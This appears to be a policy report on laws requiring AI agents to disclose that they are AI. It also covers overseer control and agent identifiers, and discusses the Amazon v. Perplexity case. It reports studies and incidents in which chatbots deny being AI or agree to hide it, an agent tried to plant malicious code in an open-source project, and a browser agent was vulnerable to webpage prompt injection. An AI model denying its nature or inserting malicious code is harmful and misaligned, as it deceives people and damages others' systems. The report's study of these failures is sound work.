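The Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It applies only when there is "almost no doubt" about what the person is dealing with, and a general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant available only to professional developers would qualify. The agent in Ju and Aral's experiment probably would not. Nearly all its partners identified it as an AI, but participants also took many human partners for AIs, so a good deal of doubt remained.

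One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions, but warns that too many notices cause "banner blindness". An agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. Yan and colleagues' agents, which laughed off questions about whether they were AI, would clearly break this rule.

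### American state laws

California's bot law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). An operator that discloses the bot is not liable.

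An operator that hides its use of a bot but tells the truth about everything else therefore seems to be within the law. If the timber agent emailed a clerk in California with a genuine request for half the load on Thursday, failing to disclose that it was an AI would not by itself break the law. Schwartz (2019) noted early on that the prohibition has significant built-in limitations.

A California bill, AB 410, would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. It passed the Assembly, but a committee held it back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). California has instead added duties for particular kinds of chatbot.

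SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) requires the platform's operator to give clear notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to disclose anyway. SB 1119, signed in 2026, bars companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports.

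SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, covers some of these bots from January 2027. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a human within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. This gives customers who learn they are talking to a chatbot a way to reach a person, which disclosure alone does not provide.

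Utah mainly requires disclosure when someone asks. Under Utah Legislature's *13-77-103 Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier using generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. People in regulated occupations must disclose high-risk uses of AI even if nobody asks. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 13-77-104* (2026) describes a safe harbour that protects a supplier from enforcement if its AI clearly discloses itself from the outset. This gives cautious suppliers a reason to disclose before they are asked.

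Utah Legislature's *13-72a-203 Disclosure requirements* (2025) requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before a user's first use, when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Utah's general AI disclosure law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

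Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in trade requires disclosure in more situations than Utah's. A business that uses a chatbot or similar technology with consumers must give a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they were dealing with a human. The consumer doesn't have to ask, and nobody has to prove that the business intended to deceive.

China's main disclosure rule, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, has been in force since January 2023. It requires providers of services that imitate human conversation or voices to label the output prominently if it could confuse or mislead the public. Separate labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

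| Law | Who must tell whom | Trigger | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 50(1)** | Providers, to people the AI interacts with | Interaction, unless obvious | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **California, SB 1001** | Bot users, to people in California | Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | No set time | None in the law itself |
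| **California, SB 243** | Companion chatbot platforms, to users | Reasonable person misled, or known minor | No set time; reminders every three hours for minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| **California, AB 1609 (from 2027)** | Large businesses, to customers | Reasonable person likely to be misled | No set time | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per further violation |
| **Utah, general rule** | Suppliers, to consumers | A clear question | When asked | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
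| **Maine** | Businesses, to consumers | Reasonable consumer might be misled | No set time | Penalties for unfair trade practices |
| **China, Deep Synthesis Provisions** | Service providers, to the public | Risk of confusing the public | With the output | Set by other laws |

The maximum European fine is the higher of the two figures, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower. A small software company with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

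### One call about an unpaid bill

Suppose the sales clerk gets a call at home from "Sam", an AI agent at the company that monitors his burglar alarm. The clerk owes 240 in unpaid bills, and Sam offers to spread the debt over six months if he renews his contract for a year. Everything Sam says about the debt and the contract is true, but Sam sounds human and does not mention being an AI.

Sam's call breaks EU rules because Sam did not say at the start that it was an AI calling for the alarm company. A text message would need an equivalent notice. If the alarm company bought the agent from someone else, the seller is responsible for its design.

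In California, SB 1001 would probably not apply. It covers bots that communicate online, and although Sam is hiding its identity, it is not deceiving the clerk about the offer. The law could apply if Sam made the offer in a website chat and posed as a sympathetic employee to make a false deadline more believable. SB 243 would not apply because Sam is only a customer service bot. From January 2027, AB 1609 would require a disclosure if the alarm company is large enough, and the clerk could ask for a human.

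An older Californian rule covers automatic dialling devices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), a natural voice must first introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear the prerecorded message and disclose any artificial voice in it. Sam generates its replies during the call, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover it.

In Utah, Sam could make the whole offer without saying that it is an AI, unless the clerk clearly asked. The question "Am I talking to a person?" would require Sam to tell him, but a remark that Sam sounded a bit odd probably would not. In Maine, the clerk would be entitled to a notice without asking, because a reasonable consumer might take Sam for a human. China's rule would require a prominent label for much the same reason.

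When the AI is disclosed can affect what the clerk agrees to, as it did with the loan customers. A rule that requires disclosure only when someone asks lets a company make its full pitch before identifying the AI, which Article 50 does not allow.

The clerk has less protection at work than at home. The Utah and Maine duties concern consumers, and AB 1609 exempts lines meant for business-to-business dealings, so none of the three would cover the furniture maker's email about oak boards. The EU duty still applies, because the European Commission says an agent must also inform people who act for a company.

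### Giving the overseer control

The clerk learns from a notice that Sam is an AI, but he cannot inspect Sam's instructions or stop Sam from calling other customers. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with the people who have that kind of control, but only over high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. It would not normally apply to a timber-ordering agent.

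Suppose the furniture maker uses an AI to rank applicants for a joiner's job, and the owner reviews the ranking. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be provided in a form that lets her understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The system must also enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

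The owner already knows that the ranking comes from an AI, so a label would add no information. Supervision seems to require more than knowing who did the work, since managers in the experiment also checked drafts about equally well under every label.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still relied on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but an employer would decide how long the overseer has to read each application. They also think the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly describes how hard it is to define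 when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised her own bias.

Article 14 does not yet apply either. The amendments of July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, with 2 December 2027 the new date for systems such as the one that ranks applicants (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For 16 months, EU law will therefore require AIs to identify themselves to counterparts but will not yet require that overseers be able to control the high-risk ones.

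Neither set of rules may cover reviewers such as the bookkeeper. If she finds the agent's timber orders in a shared folder, she is not interacting with the agent directly, so Article 50(1) probably doesn't entitle her to notice. The Commission recommends that agents identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and validation, but this applies more clearly to the owner who gave the instructions than to a bookkeeper who only checks the results.

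Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says this review must examine the substance, so correcting spelling does not count. The exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has vouched for the text, but less sense if readers have a right to know who wrote it.

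### Why people might have a right to know

One practical reason the European Commission gives for Article 50(1) is that people who know they are dealing with an AI can adjust their trust and avoid relying on it too much. The evidence for this is mixed. Labels helped people learn which partners in the investment game returned more, but they did not make policy messages less persuasive.

The Commission also appeals to personal autonomy and human dignity, a reason that would apply even if disclosure never improved anyone's decisions. People choose how to treat a caller partly based on who they think is calling. The clerk might tell Sam about his divorce to explain the missed payments, or accept a slightly worse plan because he doesn't want to make the caller's day harder. If the alarm company lets him believe that Sam is human, it benefits from his candour and consideration under a false impression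 it could easily have corrected. He has a complaint even if the plan is the best available and he would have accepted it from a caller he knew was an AI.

Lori Wilson, the Assembly member who wrote AB 410, says in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that Californians have a right to know "who—or what" they are interacting with online. But this argument supports a ban on lying more strongly than a duty to volunteer the information. When Sam answers a sincere question falsely, it creates a false belief about something the clerk has shown he cares about, whereas silence only leaves his existing belief in place.

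Whether silence about an AI's identity is deceptive depends on what people assume. If most people who get a friendly call think the caller is human, an operator who doesn't disclose the AI knowingly benefits from their mistake. If AI callers become so common that people no longer assume either way, silence will mislead fewer people and the argument for an automatic notice will weaken, but the duty to answer truthfully when asked will be as strong as before. Even now, a rule that requires disclosure only when someone asks doesn't protect people who are so convinced the caller is human that they never ask.

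People can also waive a right. Participants in a study by Dvorak and colleagues rated secret use of ChatGPT slightly more appropriate than open use, so some people evidently do not mind secret use. This is a reason to let people opt out of notices themselves, as the timber supplier could do in its contract, but not to let operators decide for them.

### Lost efficiency and ignored notices

Disclosure can have drawbacks, as it did when people cooperated less with a disclosed bot. On the rights-based view, an operator still cannot justify deceiving people by pointing to gains they never agreed to pursue through deception. The losses are also easy to exaggerate. The company may see the fall in loan sales as lost efficiency, but some of the customers who declined may have been better off without the loan.

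A harder objection is that people ignore notices. If the clerk never takes in the words "AI-powered", the law has done little for his right to know. Even some of the managers whose only task was to examine drafts closely missed the label saying who had written them.

However, missing a notice is different from reading it and carrying on as before. Most readers of the policy messages believed the AI label but found the message about as persuasive anyway, which is their choice to make. The objection is therefore strongest against notices that people overlook. Better placement could partly solve this, since a spoken sentence at the start of Sam's call is much harder to miss than a line in the alarm company's terms.

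### Catching an undisclosed AI

Disclosure laws are hard to enforce because people who don't know they were deceived don't complain. The difficulty also depends on what triggers the duty to disclose. Under SB 1001, a prosecutor has to prove what the operator intended, while under Utah's rule, someone must have asked a clear question and be able to show what the AI answered.

The European duty is easier to test because it concerns how providers design their systems. An inspector could call Sam, listen for the notice and then ask whether Sam is human, without finding a customer it had deceived. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

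In 2024, WIRED journalists tested a customer service bot from the company Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but when the testers suggested that the patient, Jessica, might feel uncomfortable talking to one, it agreed to hide its identity from her. It changed its position only when they prompted it to think about its ethical standards. The test covered one product and newer ones may behave better, but it points to a problem for Article 50(1), because an operator can persuade an agent to drop a disclosure that the provider built in. The European Commission holds providers responsible for keeping people informed throughout a system's life, whoever deploys it, so a disclosure that an operator can remove this easily would probably not comply.

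SB 243 lets users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they have suffered an "injury in fact", according to LegiScan's text of the law. A user who merely learns that her confidant was a chatbot may struggle to show such an injury, although this is the wrong that the rights-based argument describes. Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and a fine of $5,000 is trivial for a business with revenue of $500 million, though the total could rise quickly if courts treat each customer as a separate violation.

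Fraudsters will ignore all of these laws. The committee analysing AB 410 accepted this, but hoped that widespread disclosure by honest businesses would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. Disclosure could also make people less vigilant. If every legitimate AI caller announces itself, the clerk may come to assume that any caller who doesn't is human, and so be more likely to believe a dishonest AI.

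## Agents acting online: who is told and who can intervene

A company that deploys an agent nearly always knows that the agent is an AI. The people who run the websites it visits, the suppliers it emails and the programmers who receive its code may not know, although they may be the first to see a mistake. If the furniture maker's agent orders 400 oak boards instead of 40, the supplier's clerk could notice when he reads the order, but the owner might not notice until the lorry arrives.

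The clerk does not control the agent, but he can intervene. He can set limits, such as accepting orders from AI agents automatically only up to a certain value. He can also ask for a human to confirm an order, report the error to the furniture maker, or refuse to deal with the agent.

A clerk who knows he is dealing with an AI may still not intervene. In Getu and colleagues' study, participants stepped in more for teammates they knew were artificial. In Wiles and colleagues' study, however, managers checked drafts about equally well under every label. But a clerk cannot apply a limit meant for AI agents if he thinks a human sent the order.

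### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A customer can tell the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, and it will shop through her account. According to the appeals court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site.

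Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not let Perplexity's AI products use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that identifies a browser or program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon argued that this broke its terms of service and two computer-access laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart.

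Perplexity argues that the agent acts for its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, quotes the company's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for someone. If an Amazon customer gave her password to a human assistant, Amazon would not know who was typing, and few people would think it had a right to know.

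The comparison is a good argument that the customer's permission should count, but a weaker one against the software identifying itself, because the same software acts for many customers and a single flaw can affect all of them. Staufer and colleagues note that in 2025 security researchers found vulnerabilities in Comet that could make it treat text on a malicious webpage as a command. A shop that wanted to hold Comet's orders until Perplexity fixed such a flaw would need to know which orders came from Comet.

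The courts have concentrated on whose permission counts. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, suspended that order during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. As Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* summarises the reasoning, it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. (The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.)

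Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings.

None of this settles whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. The appeals court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principles for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The EU's duty to inform may not help a website either, because it protects people who interact with an AI, and usually nobody at a large online shop reads individual orders.

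The appeals court also relied on the fact that the customer directs the Assistant, but someone who directs an agent at the start of a task may not be able to control it during the task. Staufer and colleagues found that once Comet's users had sent a request, they could not easily intervene until the task was finished. If the Assistant puts the wrong item in the basket, Amazon may therefore be better placed than the customer to stop the order.

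### AI-assisted code in public software projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but the change is not added until the project's maintainers approve it. This gives maintainers more power over an agent's work than most other people the agent deals with. But their time is limited, and an AI can produce changes much faster than people can review them.

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose AI assistance. Under its guidelines as of early 2026, a contribution made with an AI tool should carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. A human, not an AI agent, must add a separate "Signed-off-by" line certifying the right to submit the code, and must take full responsibility for the contribution.

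The project's stated reasons are that tools can increase the number of contributions, reviewers' time is scarce, and maintainers can use that time better if they know which parts came from a tool. Under the guidelines, each maintainer can treat the code like any other, ask for extra tests, ask the contributor to explain how it works, put it lower in the queue, or reject it. So the "Assisted-by" line helps a maintainer decide how closely to review the code, and the "Signed-off-by" line identifies someone she can question.

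Controlled evidence on whether such labels change code review seems to be lacking. Researchers would have to send maintainers the same change with and without the label, because a difference in acceptance rates between existing labelled and unlabelled code could come from a difference in quality. Unlike the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, maintainers can choose which changes to open, and the label may affect that choice more than it affects how well they read the code.

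Maintainers can also judge code on its merits when nobody has disclosed that an AI submitted it. Pinsent Masons reports that during a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The institute, which was operating the agent, separately noticed unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American.

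### What deployed agents disclose by default

Staufer and colleagues compiled public information on 30 AI agents as of 31 December 2025 and published it in February 2026. The agents include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented default for disclosing to users or third parties that the agent is an AI.

Staufer and colleagues write that "most agents do not disclose their AI nature", which goes further than their evidence. They read documentation and did not test how the agents behaved, so an agent without a documented policy might still introduce itself as an AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports more carefully that most agents do not clearly document whether they identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures also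 predate August 2026, when the EU's duty to inform began to apply, so more agents may now disclose that they are AI.

Agents were just as inconsistent in identifying themselves to websites. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used strings and addresses that made them look like a person's browser. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a bot that copies content.

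Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. These platforms generally leave it to the business to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The furniture maker and its software supplier might each assume that the other would add a notice.

Operators may find an agent hard to supervise even when they know exactly what they have deployed. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms operators could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. Operators who can see less of their agent's work depend more on those it deals with to report mistakes.

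### Asking an agent whether it is human

A clerk who suspects he is dealing with an AI can ask, but he may not get a true answer. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the AI Security Institute gave 17 text models roles, such as a bank's customer service representative, with no instructions about disclosure, and then asked whether they were AI. The questions came from 784 people in 49 countries, who had written or recorded what they would say to find out. The researchers ran each test five times, across 24 scenarios and five languages.

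These are some of the estimated rates at which models disclosed that they were AI when someone asked directly:

| Model | Disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 92.3% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 85.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 66.0% |
| **Grok 4** | 41.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 30.5% |
| **GPT-4o** | 12.6% |
| **Mistral Large** | 7.8% |

Six models that accept speech disclosed that they were AI between 10% and 57% of the time. Across the whole evaluation, about 45% of responses disclosed this, 20% were evasive and 35% claimed to be human. So if a business gives its agent a job title and a few facts about the customer, the agent may deny being an AI without the business asking for this or knowing about it.

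Question wording accounted for more of the variation among text responses (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so an inspector who tested an agent with one or two standard questions could easily get a misleading result.

Operators can strongly influence whether a model discloses that it is an AI. The researchers took the three text models and three speech models with the highest disclosure rates and tested them in English under different instructions. With no assigned role, the models disclosed 75% to 91% of the time. Adding one sentence that instructed them never to say they were AI lowered the range to 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 90% to below 5%. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, had also found that instructions could suppress disclosure, in a smaller, 20-question test.

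An operator can also get a model to disclose that it is an AI more often by adding one sentence to its instructions. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, collected 19,200 responses from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The questions were about expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?", so the study measured whether models failed to mention that they were AI, not whether they denied it. Models mentioned it in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one. In a further experiment with a neurosurgeon role, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%. Telling the models to "always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%.

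It is hard to say how much newer models have improved. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona and asked each model five questions 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. The disclosure rates of 3% to 27% in *RealityTest* are slightly better, but the instructions and questions were different. The newest models in *RealityTest* were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released successors that may behave differently.

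Better answers would also help only the people who ask. In *RealityTest*, people were told to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI, yet only 31% of their responses asked this directly. Others were personal questions such as "Are you married?", and 37% did not clearly probe at all. A law like Utah's, which depends on a clear question, would not have protected people in most of these cases.

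### How an agent identifier would work

If each of an agent's messages carried an identifier that counterparts could check, they would not need to ask about the sender. A useful identifier would state that the sender is an AI, who operates it and whom to contact about a problem. A user-agent string could hold this information, but it is only text, so anyone could copy it. Checking the sender's internet address works for agents that run on a company's own servers, but probably not for one like the Assistant, which works through the browser on a customer's computer.

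A digital signature is harder to fake. Suppose the furniture maker's agent places orders through the timber supplier's website:

1. The furniture maker creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website, along with its name, a contact and a statement that the key belongs to an AI agent.
2. When the agent sends an order, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the details of the request, including the time and an expiry time.
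3. The supplier's website fetches the public key from the furniture maker's website.
4. It checks the signature against the key and the request. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different key, and the expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a copied request.

In symbols:

signature = sign(private key, request details)

valid or invalid = verify(public key, request details, signature)

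ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests this way, and Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the user who gave the order, so a supplier with a complaint would know only to contact OpenAI.

It is not always obvious whose name an identifier should carry. With Comet, the customer sets the task and Perplexity's servers work out each step. The customer should be told if the Assistant buys the wrong batteries once, but Perplexity has to fix the problem if the Assistant misreads the quantity box on every order. An identifier for such a product would need to list two contacts, or one company that reliably passes messages on.

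The supplier learns from a valid signature who controls the key, but not whether that company is honest, what it told the agent to do, whether a human approved this order or whether anyone will answer the contact address. A visitor without a signature could be a human or an agent whose operator never signed up.

Email already has part of such a system. Mail servers routinely sign messages on behalf of a company's domain, so the clerk's software can check that an email came from the furniture maker. The signature doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

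### Privacy and exclusion

A permanent identifier could expose people's private lives. If someone's agent used the same key everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site could compare records and work out that they had the same customer. The agent could use a different key for each site to prevent this. For private individuals, the company that provides the agent could also hold the customer's name, forward complaints and reveal the name only in serious cases, such as fraud. Errors would then take longer to correct, which seems acceptable for a person buying books but not for a business ordering timber.

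The objection is weaker where customers log in. Amazon already knows whose account the Assistant is using, so an "AI" label would reveal only that the customer uses an agent. That could still be sensitive for someone who uses one because she cannot see the screen, though the label would reveal less about her as more people use agents for convenience.

The more serious worry is that agents that identify themselves will be shut out. The string that Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Counterparts might also keep dealing with an agent but offer it worse terms, as players did in the group bargaining game. The appeals court gave weight to the interests of customers who want to use agents, writing that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides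 Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). A shop could also have selfish reasons to keep agents out, for example if it earns money from adverts that only human shoppers look at.

A law could require that agents be identified without giving every business or project an unlimited right to refuse them. A very large marketplace might have to give a reason for blocking agents, such as fraud or overloaded servers, while volunteer maintainers and small suppliers, such as timber yards, would remain free to refuse them. One argument for this difference is that a customer can easily find another timber yard but may have no good alternative to the marketplace.

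Hiding agents' identities can also be unfair to careful operators, because a website that cannot tell agents apart may respond to a careless one by restricting all traffic that looks automated. If agents identify their operators, the website can block the careless one and keep serving the rest.

Despite these replies, operators have little reason to identify their agents as long as doing so mainly makes the agents easier to block. They might do it if websites offered identified agents something in return, such as higher order limits or fewer checks that the visitor is human.

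### A purchasing agent and its supplier

Suppose the order for 400 oak boards reaches the timber supplier through a purchasing service, whose AI agent buys for many workshops. At £30 a board, the order comes to £12,000, but the furniture maker meant to spend £1,200. The service discloses in its message that an AI placed the order, but does not name its customer until the supplier accepts.

The label alone lets the clerk apply a general rule, such as holding any AI order above £5,000 until a human confirms it. He can also refuse the order, but the agent may then send it to another timber yard. If he asks the agent to check the quantity, it may confirm 400 because it is working from the same mistaken figure.

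If he knows the order comes from the furniture maker, he can look up its account and see that it has never bought more than 60 boards at a time. He can then phone the owner, who can correct the order, pause the agent and find out where the extra zero came from.

| What the clerk wants to do | Is an "AI" label enough? | What a named operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold large AI orders for confirmation** | Yes | A limit suited to this customer |
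| **Refuse the order** | Yes | The option of refusing one careless operator instead of all agents |
| **Get a human to confirm it** | Only if the agent passes the request on | A person he can contact directly |
| **Compare it with earlier orders** | No | The customer's history |
| **Get the agent's mistake corrected** | No | Someone who can change its instructions |
| **Recover the cost of boards already cut** | No | Someone to send the bill to |

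Emails from the furniture maker's own agent have the opposite problem, because they carry the company's name but aren't labeled as coming from an AI. The clerk can phone the company, check the account and send a bill, but he doesn't know to apply his rule for large AI orders. He may also assume that a human buyer has counted the boards.

A company name helps only if someone there takes responsibility for the agent. Staff who think of the agent as an employee may treat the mistake as the agent's own. A phone number for someone who can pause the agent would help the clerk more than the address of the purchasing inbox, especially if the agent also answers that inbox.
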